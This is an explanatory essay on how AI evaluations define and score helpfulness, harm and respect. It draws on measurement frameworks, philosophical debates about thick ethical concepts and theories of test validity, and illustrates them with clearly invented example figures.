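# Measuring helpfulness, harm and respect in AI evaluation, and who should define them

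## How an AI system gets a score for helpfulness or harm

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. Developers test their models before releasing them, governments and outside organisations also run tests, and buyers and regulators read the results. Many tests measure skill, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code that runs. Others measure how often a chatbot helps its users, how often it does harm, and whether it treats people with respect.

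An AI system's conduct is harder to score than its skill, in large part because of the words used to describe conduct. Calling a reply "harmful" both describes and condemns it, which is why philosophers class harm as a "thick" concept. Before anyone can count harmful replies, someone has to decide which replies are harmful, and that decision is a value judgement even when it appears in a technical appendix.

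### What an evaluation consists of

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks that testers give a model. Nine governments and the European Union drew up the guide, which notes that others call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the activity as a whole. The second usage is more convenient because it distinguishes a benchmark, which is one set of tasks with its own scoring method, from an evaluation, which may draw on several benchmarks.

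Each task in a test is called an item. In a mathematics benchmark, the item is a problem with a known answer, and a program compares the model's answer with the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading research conferences and found that 81.3% used this kind of exact matching for at least part of their scoring. In a test of harmfulness, the item is usually a message to the chatbot, such as a request for help with stalking someone, and there is no answer key. Testers therefore write a rubric, which lists the scoring levels and the criteria a reply must meet to reach each one.

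People called annotators then read the replies and apply the rubric. They may be specialists, members of a particular social group, or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Testers can also use another large language model (LLM) to grade the replies with the rubric, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. In the sample that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% of benchmarks used model judges for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings. Those papers appeared between 2018 and 2024, so the share using model judges is probably higher now.

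Testers then calculate a score, usually a percentage. For example, Anthropic published a "harmless response rate" for its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Its testers sent the model harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the rate is the share of requests where the reply did not facilitate the harm. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. For longer conversations, Anthropic's internal policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. Each conversation is graded against a rubric for its area of risk. Because the rubrics differ, Anthropic advises against comparing scores across areas.

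Model judges need checking, and the International Network advises testers to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that choosing to automate leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. A separate question is which people should supply the human judgements. The guide defines a rubric as a framework "developed with domain experts", and the definition mentions no other contributors.

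### From a loose idea to a number

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published a general account of how researchers turn a contested idea into a measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI in *Position*. Their version has four levels. The top level, the background concept, is the whole loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. The second, the systematized concept, is an explicit definition that picks some of those meanings and ties them to things an observer can see. The third, the measuring instrument, is whatever turns replies into scores, such as annotation guidelines, a scoring rule or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). The fourth is the measurements themselves. The steps from each level to the next are called systematization, operationalization and application. A further process, interrogation,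 checks whether the instrument and its measurements are valid, that is, whether they measure what they are supposed to.

In Wallach and colleagues' running example, testers want to know how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what "demeaning" means. The testers might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition about dehumanizing or offensive associations and threats to people's security or dignity. Wallach and colleagues consider this still too loose, because two readers could accept the definition and disagree about most sentences. So the testers list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an inanimate object or a disease. If *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times that pattern *j* occurs in reply *i*, the score for the reply is the sum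 of *n*<sub>ij</sub> over all patterns, and the score for a set of replies is the sum of its replies' scores.

Even simple addition involves a judgement about how much each item counts. Equating people with a disease and equating them with a piece of furniture each add one to the total, though someone might reasonably think the first is worse.

Once the definition is complete, the testers build the measurement instrument. If they use human annotators, they have to decide whom to recruit. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups have experience that others lack, and crowdworkers are probably the cheapest but may need more training. The testers then write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find where annotators disagree.

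Evaluators also have to decide which replies to score. For this reason, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* that the context of use and the metric need to be defined as explicitly as the concept. The choice of replies can change a score substantially. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety scores on conversations that the company chose because its existing models were handling them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

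### The step that evaluators tend to skip

Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers often appear to go directly from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. Both come with a general definition of a stereotype, but neither explains what a stereotype looks like in text. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements had to rely on their own ideas, which may conflict. For example, one annotator can count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not, and the final score combines their judgements.

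Two reasonable definitions of the same concept, such as hate speech, can differ widely. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a shorter first version of the argument, contrasts a practical definition, speech that promotes violence, with a normative one, speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A calm essay arguing that some minority should lose the vote would meet the normative definition but probably not the practical one.

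Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they were measuring, which partly answers the complaint. But they judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example from alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as people want. A one-sentence definition, such as StereoSet's, is also much less than a systematized concept. The remaining problem is that evaluators usually don't take their definitions far enough. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) makes a similar point about "helpfulness", a label that some evaluators carry over from model training and treat as self-evident.

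The work needed to write a full definition explains much of this. Evaluators have to put their intuitions into words, list the forms that the concept can take and decide where hard cases fall, ideally after reading the literature and talking to the people concerned. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier alternative, which is to collect labels from crowdworkers, train a classifier on them and use the classifier in place of a definition.

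The same team also tried having a language model draft the definition, either from a single prompt or through several AI agents that searched the literature, simulated a panel of experts, and drafted and criticised the result. One expert per concept then graded both drafts from 1 to 5, alongside a version the researchers had compiled from published work. On hate-based rhetoric, all three got the lowest mark for clarity. On digital empathy, the single-prompt draft got 4, the published version 2 and the multi-agent draft 1. These marks are only suggestive, because each concept had a single grader and both graders were co-authors. The published definitions may also have lost something when the researchers forced prose into a rigid format. Still, the results give little reason to think that clear, ready-to-use definitions of such concepts already exist. The simulated panel is also no substitute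 for consultation, because Agarwal and colleagues meant it to produce a breadth of ideas and did not try to reproduce the views of any real group.

The complaint fits the large AI companies less well, because they have written policies. The main metric in the safety section of OpenAI's card is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed under OpenAI's own safety policies, so the company itself defines what counts as safe. OpenAI also cautions that its policies and graders change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not comparable with the newest ones. A model's score can therefore rise or fall because the company has changed what it disallows.

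### Two definitions and two rankings

In a hypothetical example, two chatbots, X and Y, both answer the same 100 messages. Definition A counts a reply as harmful only if it contains dangerous instructions. Definition B also counts demeaning advice, such as telling a disabled user to give up hope of a career.

| Harmful replies per 100 (invented figures) | Model X | Model Y | Model with fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
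| Definition A: dangerous instructions | 2 | 4 | X |
| Definition B: dangerous instructions or demeaning advice | 9 | 5 | Y |

Switching from A to B makes model Y the safer product instead of model X, even though the replies are the same, because it adds seven replies to X's total and one to Y's.

One compromise is to count a reply that is demeaning but not dangerous as some fraction *w* of a dangerous one. Then X scores 2 + 7*w* and Y scores 4 + *w*, and the scores are equal when *w* is one third. Anyone who thinks demeaning advice is less than a third as bad as dangerous instructions should prefer X, and anyone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer Y. More messages, better-trained annotators or a more accurate judge model would make the counts more reliable but would not determine *w*.

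Most of the gap between the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case Anthropic describes, the model declined to name a dose for injection and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the replies in this area actively discouraged drug use, but the graders still flagged them for their procedural detail. They used a standard that Anthropic calls deliberately conservative, because it wants to see a wide range of possible failures. That is a sensible aim for a developer looking for faults, but a nurse at a needle exchange, whose job includes giving this sort of advice, might well have judged some of those replies acceptable. Readers can't tell from the published rate how much that would narrow the gap.

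### Labelling examples and writing the definition

The testers could consult the nurse while they work out the definition (systematization), hire her as an annotator once it exists, or ask her whether the finished measure makes sense (interrogation). Wallach and colleagues think such conversations are most useful during systematization and interrogation, because when nobody has written the definition down, the choices are in guidelines and code that few people outside machine learning can engage with.

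A late check can catch omissions in a definition. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, disabled people reviewing a definition of demeaning text might point out that it leaves out the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". But the researchers add that people consulted only at this stage may still feel excluded, because others had already settled the terms.

People can take part in an evaluation by labelling or by defining, and the two are easily confused. Labelling means judging examples under a definition that others wrote, while defining means helping to decide what counts. In the invented example, testers who work with definition A could recruit a thousand disabled annotators and still report two harmful replies for model X, because the annotators would see the seven demeaning replies but have no category for them. The distinction is less clear when the definition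 is vague, because each annotator then applies their own. This gives annotators some influence over the result, but none of them can see or argue with the definition that emerges from averaging their labels.

Of the two, defining seems to be much rarer. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) notes that researchers have drawn on psychologists and linguists to define what they measure, but have done little to help community members turn their own experience into definitions. Holmes and colleagues observe that methods for involving the public mostly focus on designing AI systems and leave out evaluation. A company can also consult experts about a system's behaviour and still set the scoring standard itself. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress, but the main metric in the accompanying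 safety report was whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy, as graded by language models.

Holmes and colleagues sketch how people could define what a score measures, using the example of a rail operator that wants AI software to screen job applicants. Staff and managers begin with questions in their own words, such as whether the tool saves time or creates rework, who benefits from it, and who takes on new risks. The evaluators turn these questions into named constructs, here productivity and fairness, before deciding what to count. This involves the people concerned while the meaning of the score is still open. However, the procedure is a proposal and the rail operator an illustration, so they are not evidence that the resulting scores are better.

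People disagree about whether a score for helpfulness, harm or respect can be valid when the people the system affects had no part in defining what it measures. A careful expert working alone might write a good definition of harm, while a group of affected people might write a bad one or fail to agree on any.

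## Concepts that describe and judge at once

The word "harmful" both describes and judges. If it only described, like "longer than 200 words", an expert could define it alone and the people affected would have little reason to object. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can separate the description from the judgement in words like "harmful".

### Thick, thin and merely unclear

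In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams used "thick" for ethical concepts such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude, which he described as both world-guided and action-guiding. "Coward" is world-guided because people who have learned the word can look at a new case, agree on whether it fits, and be wrong about it. It is action-guiding because the fact that a plan is cowardly is often a reason to drop it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

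Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, evaluate without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that almost any act can be bad, but a selfish act has to involve giving oneself some priority over others. Plain descriptions, such as square or gold, carry no evaluation. The entry suggests that "painful" is also a plain description, so a measure of harm that counts only pain may not be evaluative.

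Being thick is different from being vague or disputed. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, but calling people tall neither praises nor blames them. Astronomers could argue about the definition of "planet" without disagreeing about whether planets are a good thing. Some thick concepts have very clear cases. For example, hardly anyone doubts that torturing a prisoner for fun is cruel. So the contested definitions that Bean and colleagues found in benchmarks do not by themselves show that the concepts are thick.

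The difference between thick and thin concepts may be a matter of degree. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler pointed out that fairness, autonomy, consent and well-being describe more than "good" does and less than "cruel" does. Harm and respect seem to belong with them. If so, their ordinary meanings leave more for whoever writes the definition to decide than the meaning of "cruel" does.

### Anderson's three conditions

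Anderson (2002), in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, gave a more exact test, which she applied to intelligence. A concept is thick if it meets three conditions:

- Empirical facts guide people in applying it.
- It licenses conclusions about what to do.
- Interests and values guide what falls under it, so that the items belong together because of how they bear on some common or similar interest.

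*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) quotes these conditions and applies them to wellbeing. Parents watch how a child behaves to see whether the child is well, and act on what they find. But researchers still disagree about whether wellbeing is a state of mind, partly because they disagree about what is good for people.

Helpfulness easily meets the condition about facts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing LLM applications, defines a helpful output as one that addresses the user's underlying intent, offers information they can act on and stays within the scope of the question. A technically correct answer can fail to do any of these. What counts as helpful also depends on people's interests. A recipe, a corrected line of code and a warning about a deadline share no wording or subject, but each can serve something somebody wants or needs.

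The hard case for helpfulness is a burglar who asks how to disable an alarm. A clear, well-scoped reply meets the definition, but calling it helpful gives nobody but the burglar a reason to approve of it. Here "helpful" is like "good" in "a good knife", which rates a thing for a purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether such phrases work the same way as "cruel". Developers who publish a helpfulness score usually mean it as praise, which makes sense only if they assume that users' purposes are mostly worth serving.

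"Harmful" may condemn more firmly than "helpful" praises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports survey studies in which speakers could more easily use words like "friendly" without implying praise than words like "rude" without implying criticism. The difficulty with harm is deciding what counts as harm. Suppose a chatbot correctly and kindly explains that a patient's test results point to cancer, and the patient is distraught for weeks. Anyone can establish the distress, but whether it amounts to harm depends on how to weigh the patient's peace of mind against the chance to act on the truth in time.

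One observer might say the reply did the patient no harm, because knowing was in the patient's interest. Another might say it did some harm but was still right, which fits Williams's point that other reasons can outweigh the one a thick concept provides. The two agree on what the chatbot should have done, but a tester counting harmful replies would record none on the first view and one on the second.

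Respect is hardest to measure when a reply is polite but patronising. A wheelchair user asks which airlines carry powered chairs. The chatbot thanks them warmly, calls them an inspiration and suggests that a carer make the booking. A program that looks for insults and counts courtesies would give this reply full marks. Judging the reply properly requires looking at what the user asked and what the reply assumed about them. The reply belongs with insults because both slight the user's interest in being seen as a competent adult, and a tester who had never thought about that interest would probably not group them. Calling the reply disrespectful also gives the developer a reason to change it.

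All three concepts therefore pass Anderson's test, though helpfulness passes the condition about action only if the user's purpose is worth serving.

### Whether the judgement can be separated from the facts

Evaluators would have an easier job if "harmful" could be separated into a neutral description, which a machine could check, and a judgment that whatever fits the description is bad. The philosopher R. M. Hare held roughly this view of evaluative words. In Williams's summary, the descriptive content determines what the word applies to, and a prescription is attached to it. If that were right, someone could always invent a second word that applied to the same things but carried no judgment.

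Williams answered that there is no reason to expect such a word to exist. How people extend a concept to new cases depends on the interest behind it, so a person who ignored the interest would not know how to go on. John McDowell had made a similar argument in 1981, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it in steps:

1. Suppose that a value concept does split into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases.
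2. Then an outsider could learn the description and sort every new case correctly without understanding what the insiders value.
3. But no outsider could do this.
4. So the concept does not split in this way.

The encyclopedia gives the example of "lewd". Someone who could not imagine the sexual morality behind the word would struggle to predict which performances its users would call lewd. Step 3 is the contested premise. Its main support is that, despite a long record of attempts, nobody has managed to say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on an understanding of cruelty. This is evidence for the premise but does not prove it. Hilary Putnam also held that description and evaluation are inseparable in thick concepts.

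If these philosophers are right, a checklist will work on the cases its writers had in mind and fail on new ones. For example, to recognise a new way of demeaning people and add it to Wallach and colleagues' list of demeaning patterns, somebody has to understand why the patterns already on the list are demeaning.

This does not show that the people demeaned must write the list. Williams allowed for an "insightful observer" who learns to anticipate how a community uses its concept without sharing the community's values. The observer has to use imagination to understand why the concept matters to its members, but need not be one of them. A good anthropologist might manage it. In practice, the observer would probably have to spend a lot of time listening to the people concerned.

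*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that evaluative judgements do not reduce to observable features, but also suggests that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. Even a judge model that labelled harm exactly as people do, without obviously valuing anything, would not be a counterexample to step 3. It would have learned from text full of praise and complaint, and nobody would have produced the neutral description that McDowell's opponents need.

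### The separabilist reply

Separabilists hold that the two parts are distinct, at least in principle. Many of them also accept that an outsider would fail to predict how insiders use the word. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, show how both can be true with an analysis of "distributively just", which runs roughly as follows:

> *x* is good, and as a distribution it has properties X, Y and Z that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of the word does not specify what these properties are.

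Here "just" has two components, "good" and "has to do with distributions". Somebody who knows only that the word applies to distributions can't tell which ones are just, because that depends on which properties make a distribution good. McDowell's argument therefore shows, at most, that no neutral formula covers the same cases, not that fact and value are fused.

With other concepts, the description itself includes a second evaluation. On Elstein and Hurka's account, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm. An observer must therefore judge the value of the agent's goals before they can tell whether an act is of this type.

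On the same pattern, a harmful reply would be one that is bad because it has certain effects on people, X, Y and Z. An evaluator working alone could write that definition, but would then have to choose the effects, which is a value judgement. The advantage of the separabilist approach is that the evaluator states this judgement where others can challenge it. Simon Blackburn made a related point about men who call adult women "cute". He argued that to criticise them, we have to be able to separate the childlike, unthreatening look that the word describes from the admiration it expresses.

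Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe the same choice in lending. A bank that wants a fair loan system can compare how often it approves people from different groups, or how often it makes a particular kind of error about each group. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all cases no system can do best on every such measure at once. In simulations cited in the paper, equalising approval rates sometimes meant lending to people who could not repay, which left them worse off than a refusal would have. Publishing every metric would not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which one matters most for loans. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend first choosing a conception of fairness that suits the context and then choosing a metric, giving reasons for both choices.

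### The view that the evaluation is not in the meaning

Most philosophers on both sides assume that evaluation is part of what a thick word means. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* defends the minority view that the evaluation may be pragmatic, meaning that it comes from how people normally use the word. Väyrynen's Stanford entry sets out the linguistic evidence.

Some of that evidence favours the standard view. It sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person is cruel and not bad in any way. But people who reject the ideal of chastity are reluctant to say that someone is chaste, and just as reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is. Someone who denies or questions a claim normally doesn't commit to what it asserts, so speakers seem to take the approval for granted rather than assert it. Many people also find it acceptable to say that someone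 can be truthfully and neutrally described as chaste, whether or not chastity is a good thing. Defenders of the standard view can reply, for example, that "she isn't chaste" may suggest that she is unchaste, which would explain the reluctance to say it. Speakers' intuitions about these sentences also vary, so the evidence is far from conclusive.

Väyrynen also argues from disagreement that people can apparently discuss the same topic without sharing an evaluation of it. John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, would give incompatible accounts of a just distribution, yet they all seem to be discussing the same thing. A common explanation is that they all think just distributions are good and differ over what makes them so, but Thrasymachus despises justice, which counts against it.

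On this view, an evaluator could use "harmful" for a purely descriptive category without contradicting the word's meaning. Readers would still take a high harmfulness score as a criticism, because people use the word that way, and a definition in an appendix would probably not stop them. This is an obvious difficulty for turning thick concepts into technical terms, which Alexandrova and Fabian discuss as one strategy open to researchers. The evaluator would also still have to make value judgements, because how offensive a remark must be to count as rude seems to vary with the context, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

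Väyrynen also notes that people sometimes withhold a word they believe to be accurate because using it would mislead or be inappropriate. For example, an annotator who declines to label a cabaret act "lewd" may think the act falls outside the category, or may object to the category itself. The dataset records the same label in both cases, unless the testers give annotators a way to say they reject the term.

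The philosophical dispute thus matters less for participation than it might seem, because none of the three views determines who should define harm. If fact and value are inseparable, the person defining harm needs to understand what matters to those affected. If they are separable, that person has to state which effects are bad. If the evaluation is pragmatic, that person has to choose a category that readers will treat as a verdict anyway.

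### Whether "helpful" and "harmless" are thin

Some critics of AI alignment say that developers use helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as thin concepts, meaning formal, universal ones that leave out culturally rooted concepts such as dignity and recognition. On this view, a model can score well on all three and still miss most of what people care about in ethical life. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) makes the related criticism that the field uses "thin metrics to evaluate thick concepts".

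That paper uses "thick" in a sense closer to "thick description" than to Williams's. The phrase comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted it for accounts of behaviour that include its cultural meaning. A thick description need not evaluate anything. A metric can also be thin, meaning crude and stripped of context, while the concept it is supposed to measure is thick in Williams's sense.

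The best reply to the critics is that "helpful" and "harmless" are thick words that developers use carelessly. Hare's test for telling thick words from thin ones supports this. People can still understand someone who reverses the evaluation in a thick word, but not someone who changes its description. They understand a reviewer who calls a comedy "harmless" as an insult, but not a chemist who calls nerve gas "harmless" while warning everyone to stay away from it. With a thin word like "good", the evaluation has to stay fixed and the description can change, so listeners can understand somebody who calls torture good, even if they are appalled. Working definitions in AI have descriptive content too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* defines a harmless output as one that contains no hate speech, private information or instructions for dangerous activities.

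*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper that used helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as criteria for an AI assistant, gives the critics some support. It notes that helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to each other if being harmed is never in a person's best interest and failing to do what is in a person's best interest always harms them. Defined that way, both words come close to "good for the person", which is a very thin concept. But the paper keeps them separate because it is fairly easy in practice to tell active harm from a withheld benefit, and that difference is largely descriptive.

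*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) collects definitions of helpfulness from different studies, and they show how loosely the term is used. In one study of people working with robots, reducing human effort is a type of helpfulness. In a study of AI suggestions for design research, the dimensions of helpfulness include how unexpected a suggestion is. People welcome unexpected ideas when brainstorming, but would be alarmed if a robot arm did something unexpected. The meaning of helpfulness can reasonably vary with context, just as being generous with money differs from being generous with time, but it is careless for a developer to drop the context and report "helpfulness" as a single quantity.

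The remedy depends on which diagnosis is right. Developers would need richer words if the current ones were thin. But if the words are thick and used carelessly, replacing "harmless" with "respects dignity" would achieve little, because someone would still have to write down what counts as respecting dignity.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that tests of skill differ less from tests of helpfulness, harm and respect than they seem to, even though a mathematics problem has an answer key. Following Anderson, they point out that people use "intelligent" to praise someone while claiming to describe what that person can do. Cultures differ over which abilities count as intelligence, and so do experts within one culture.

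Some psychologists have tried to avoid the disagreement by studying Spearman's *g* instead. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that represents this shared variation. Measuring it does not seem to require deciding which abilities are admirable.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give several reasons why *g* does not remove the values. *g* covers only the most general level of ability, while researchers also study narrower domains, such as working memory, and disagree about how many there are. There are also long-standing worries that *g* itself changes with the set of tests. And when researchers explain why *g* matters, they say that it predicts education, health and success at work, outcomes that people value. The correlations are real whatever anyone values, but two people could accept all of them and still disagree about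 whether *g* is intelligence.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li extend the argument to machine-learning benchmarks, which describe what systems do and rank them as better or worse. No benchmark can cover every possible task, so its designers have to choose which ones to include. SuperGLUE, a benchmark meant to track progress towards general language understanding, averages scores on eight tasks, giving each equal weight. A different weighting could put a different model on top, as with the two invented chatbots. These choices can also affect which systems get built, because researchers and funders invest in the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks.

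Part of this argument does not show that intelligence is a thick concept. Geologists also choose which facts are worth finding, and "granite" is not a thick concept. The more relevant claim is that values help settle what counts as intelligence, and it applies to some scores more than others. Calling a model "the most intelligent" depends on a view about which abilities matter and how much, while "solved 75 of these 100 equations" is close to a plain description.

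HELM, a later benchmark for language models, is more open about this. Its designers chose tasks to represent socially important uses, included toxic language detection, and reported several measures for each use. They described their tasks and metrics as "complex and contested social constructs" and acknowledged that their selection was incomplete, so readers who value other abilities can at least see what is missing.

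## What it means for such a score to be valid

HELM acknowledges that its concepts are contested, but a benchmark can still measure a contested concept well or badly. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s because they can't directly observe most of what they test, such as intelligence and anxiety. They call such a property a construct. A valid score has to measure the right construct and support the conclusions people draw from it. The three main theories of validity differ on what this requires and on who gets to define the construct.

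### Three theories of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where no single outcome or list of topics fully defines what testers want to measure. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to behaviour and to other constructs. Researchers use the network to predict patterns in the scores, then check whether those patterns appear.

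In an invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results fit anxiety much better than ambition.

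Anyone can propose a network, but the people who use the construct have to accept it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Somebody who rejects the author's theory has to validate the test again under their own definition. A disability organisation that rejected a developer's definition of harm would have to do the same. However, the requirement to accept the network applies to people who use a test, such as counsellors, rather than people who take it.

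The psychologist Samuel Messick published a broader theory in 1989. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates the theory's claim that validity is a property of the interpretations and actions people base on a test's scores, not of the test itself. A harmlessness score might therefore be valid for a developer looking for faults but not for a hospital choosing a chatbot. Messick also held that values are part of what a score means, because a label such as "competence" carries a judgement that often leads people to act.

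On this theory, a test can go wrong in two ways. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Something unrelated to the construct can also affect the scores, as when difficult wording in a history test lowers the marks of poor readers. Bad social consequences count against a test's validity only if they come from one of these faults. If an accurate test leads to unwelcome decisions, Messick regards that as a problem of social policy.

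Messick recommends looking at a test from several value perspectives to expose hidden assumptions. Affected people could supply these perspectives, but researchers could also imagine them. Messick says expert professional judgement is the traditional way to check a test's content.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler theory in *The concept of validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity in this sense doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

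The first condition is hard to meet for a concept like harm. A model may well have a stable tendency to refuse dangerous requests, since developers train models to do so. But if "harmfulness" covers insults, bad medical advice and leaked home addresses, there may be no single attribute behind the score. Even if there is one, somebody still has to decide that "harmful" refers to it and not to something similar. The standard of validity may also be a human decision. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, questions whether a causal link can make an instrument valid regardless of the purpose of measuring.

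### What testers can check without asking anyone

Textbooks also distinguish several kinds of validity, which most theorists now treat as different kinds of evidence about the same thing.

**Face validity** means that an instrument looks as if it measures the construct. Testers can read the items and judge this for themselves, but they have to ask affected people how the items look to them. Face validity is weak evidence. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, yet it turned out to be more reliable than human touch.

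**Content validity** means that an instrument covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the full range of possible items and sample from it systematically. Once someone has written down that range, an expert can check the items against it without consulting anyone. It is much harder for experts to check whether the range itself is right, because they are unlikely to notice that a harm they have never heard of is missing. This is why many health researchers treat patient involvement as a condition of content validity.

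**Convergent validity** means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and **discriminant validity** means that they don't agree too closely with measures of different constructs. Testers can calculate both from scores alone, but they have to decide which measures should agree, and agreement is weaker evidence if people with the same assumptions wrote all the measures.

**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use the scores. Messick rejected it as a separate kind of validity but included consequences in the general concept. Records can show testers some consequences, such as how many applicants a hiring tool turned away after the tool passed a fairness test. But records don't include what nobody thought to log, such as patients who stop asking a chatbot about their illness because it lectures them. Testers can therefore check only some of the consequences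 unless they ask the people affected, and those people may also disagree with testers about which consequences are bad.

### Two scales with the same gap

Suppose disrespect consists of insults and patronising remarks. Scale A is a program that counts insults, and scale B is a judge model that rates hostility from 1 to 5. Neither detects patronising remarks, such as the chatbot's earlier reply to the wheelchair user. Testers apply both scales to five models.

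| Model (invented figures) | Scale A: insults per 1,000 replies | Scale B: hostility rating | Patronising remarks per 1,000 replies | All disrespectful remarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The two scales correlate at 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent convergent evidence. Model P scores as the most respectful on both, although it makes the most disrespectful remarks overall. The ranking on scale A correlates at −0.4 with the ranking by all disrespectful remarks.

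Agreement between two scales can't reveal what both leave out. Suppose each scale measures a model's tendency to insult people, plus some random error of its own. If the tendency has variance *V* across models and each scale's error has variance *E*, the correlation between the scales is *V*/(*V* + *E*). The correlation doesn't depend on the tendency to patronise people, which neither scale measures. Testing more models would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, but the scales would still not measure patronising behaviour.

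A disabled person reading some of model P's replies would probably notice the problem quickly, and a careful expert might too. The omission would matter much less if the models that insult people were the same ones that patronise them, because the ranking would then stay roughly the same. But testers can find out whether they are the same models only by measuring both insults and patronising replies.

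### The charge that validation avoids theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) think Cronbach and Meehl's method of construct validation is defensible in principle. But in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, they argue that wellbeing researchers in practice rely mainly on statistics and neglect theories of what wellbeing is.

One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-item questionnaire. Its developers validated it in 1985 and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers. Scores from 53 elderly people in Illinois also correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview, which is adequate by the standards of the field. Since then, its defenders have argued that scores are associated in plausible ways with money, relationships, suicide and other parts of life.

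Alexandrova and Haybron object that almost any correlation can seem plausible, since it is common sense both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't. Two measures could give opposite answers about whether money or friendship matters more, and both could pass as valid. Real questionnaires differ in a similar way. People's evaluations of their lives as a whole follow material prosperity more closely, while their reports of their feelings are more closely related to things like having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because these respond more to income and governance, but that is an advantage only if wellbeing depends heavily on those things, which can't be determined from the statistics.

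The other example is PANAS, a questionnaire that asks how far each of 20 mood words applies to a person. The words include "alert" and "attentive", but not joy, sadness, tranquillity or stress. Its developers shortened a long list of English mood terms using factor analysis, which groups items by how people's answers to them correlate. This removed words that added little statistically, whether or not the feelings they named were important. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also assess "normative validity", or whether a measure reflects what makes the construct important. If no theory of wellbeing treats what a measure captures as important, that should count against the measure.

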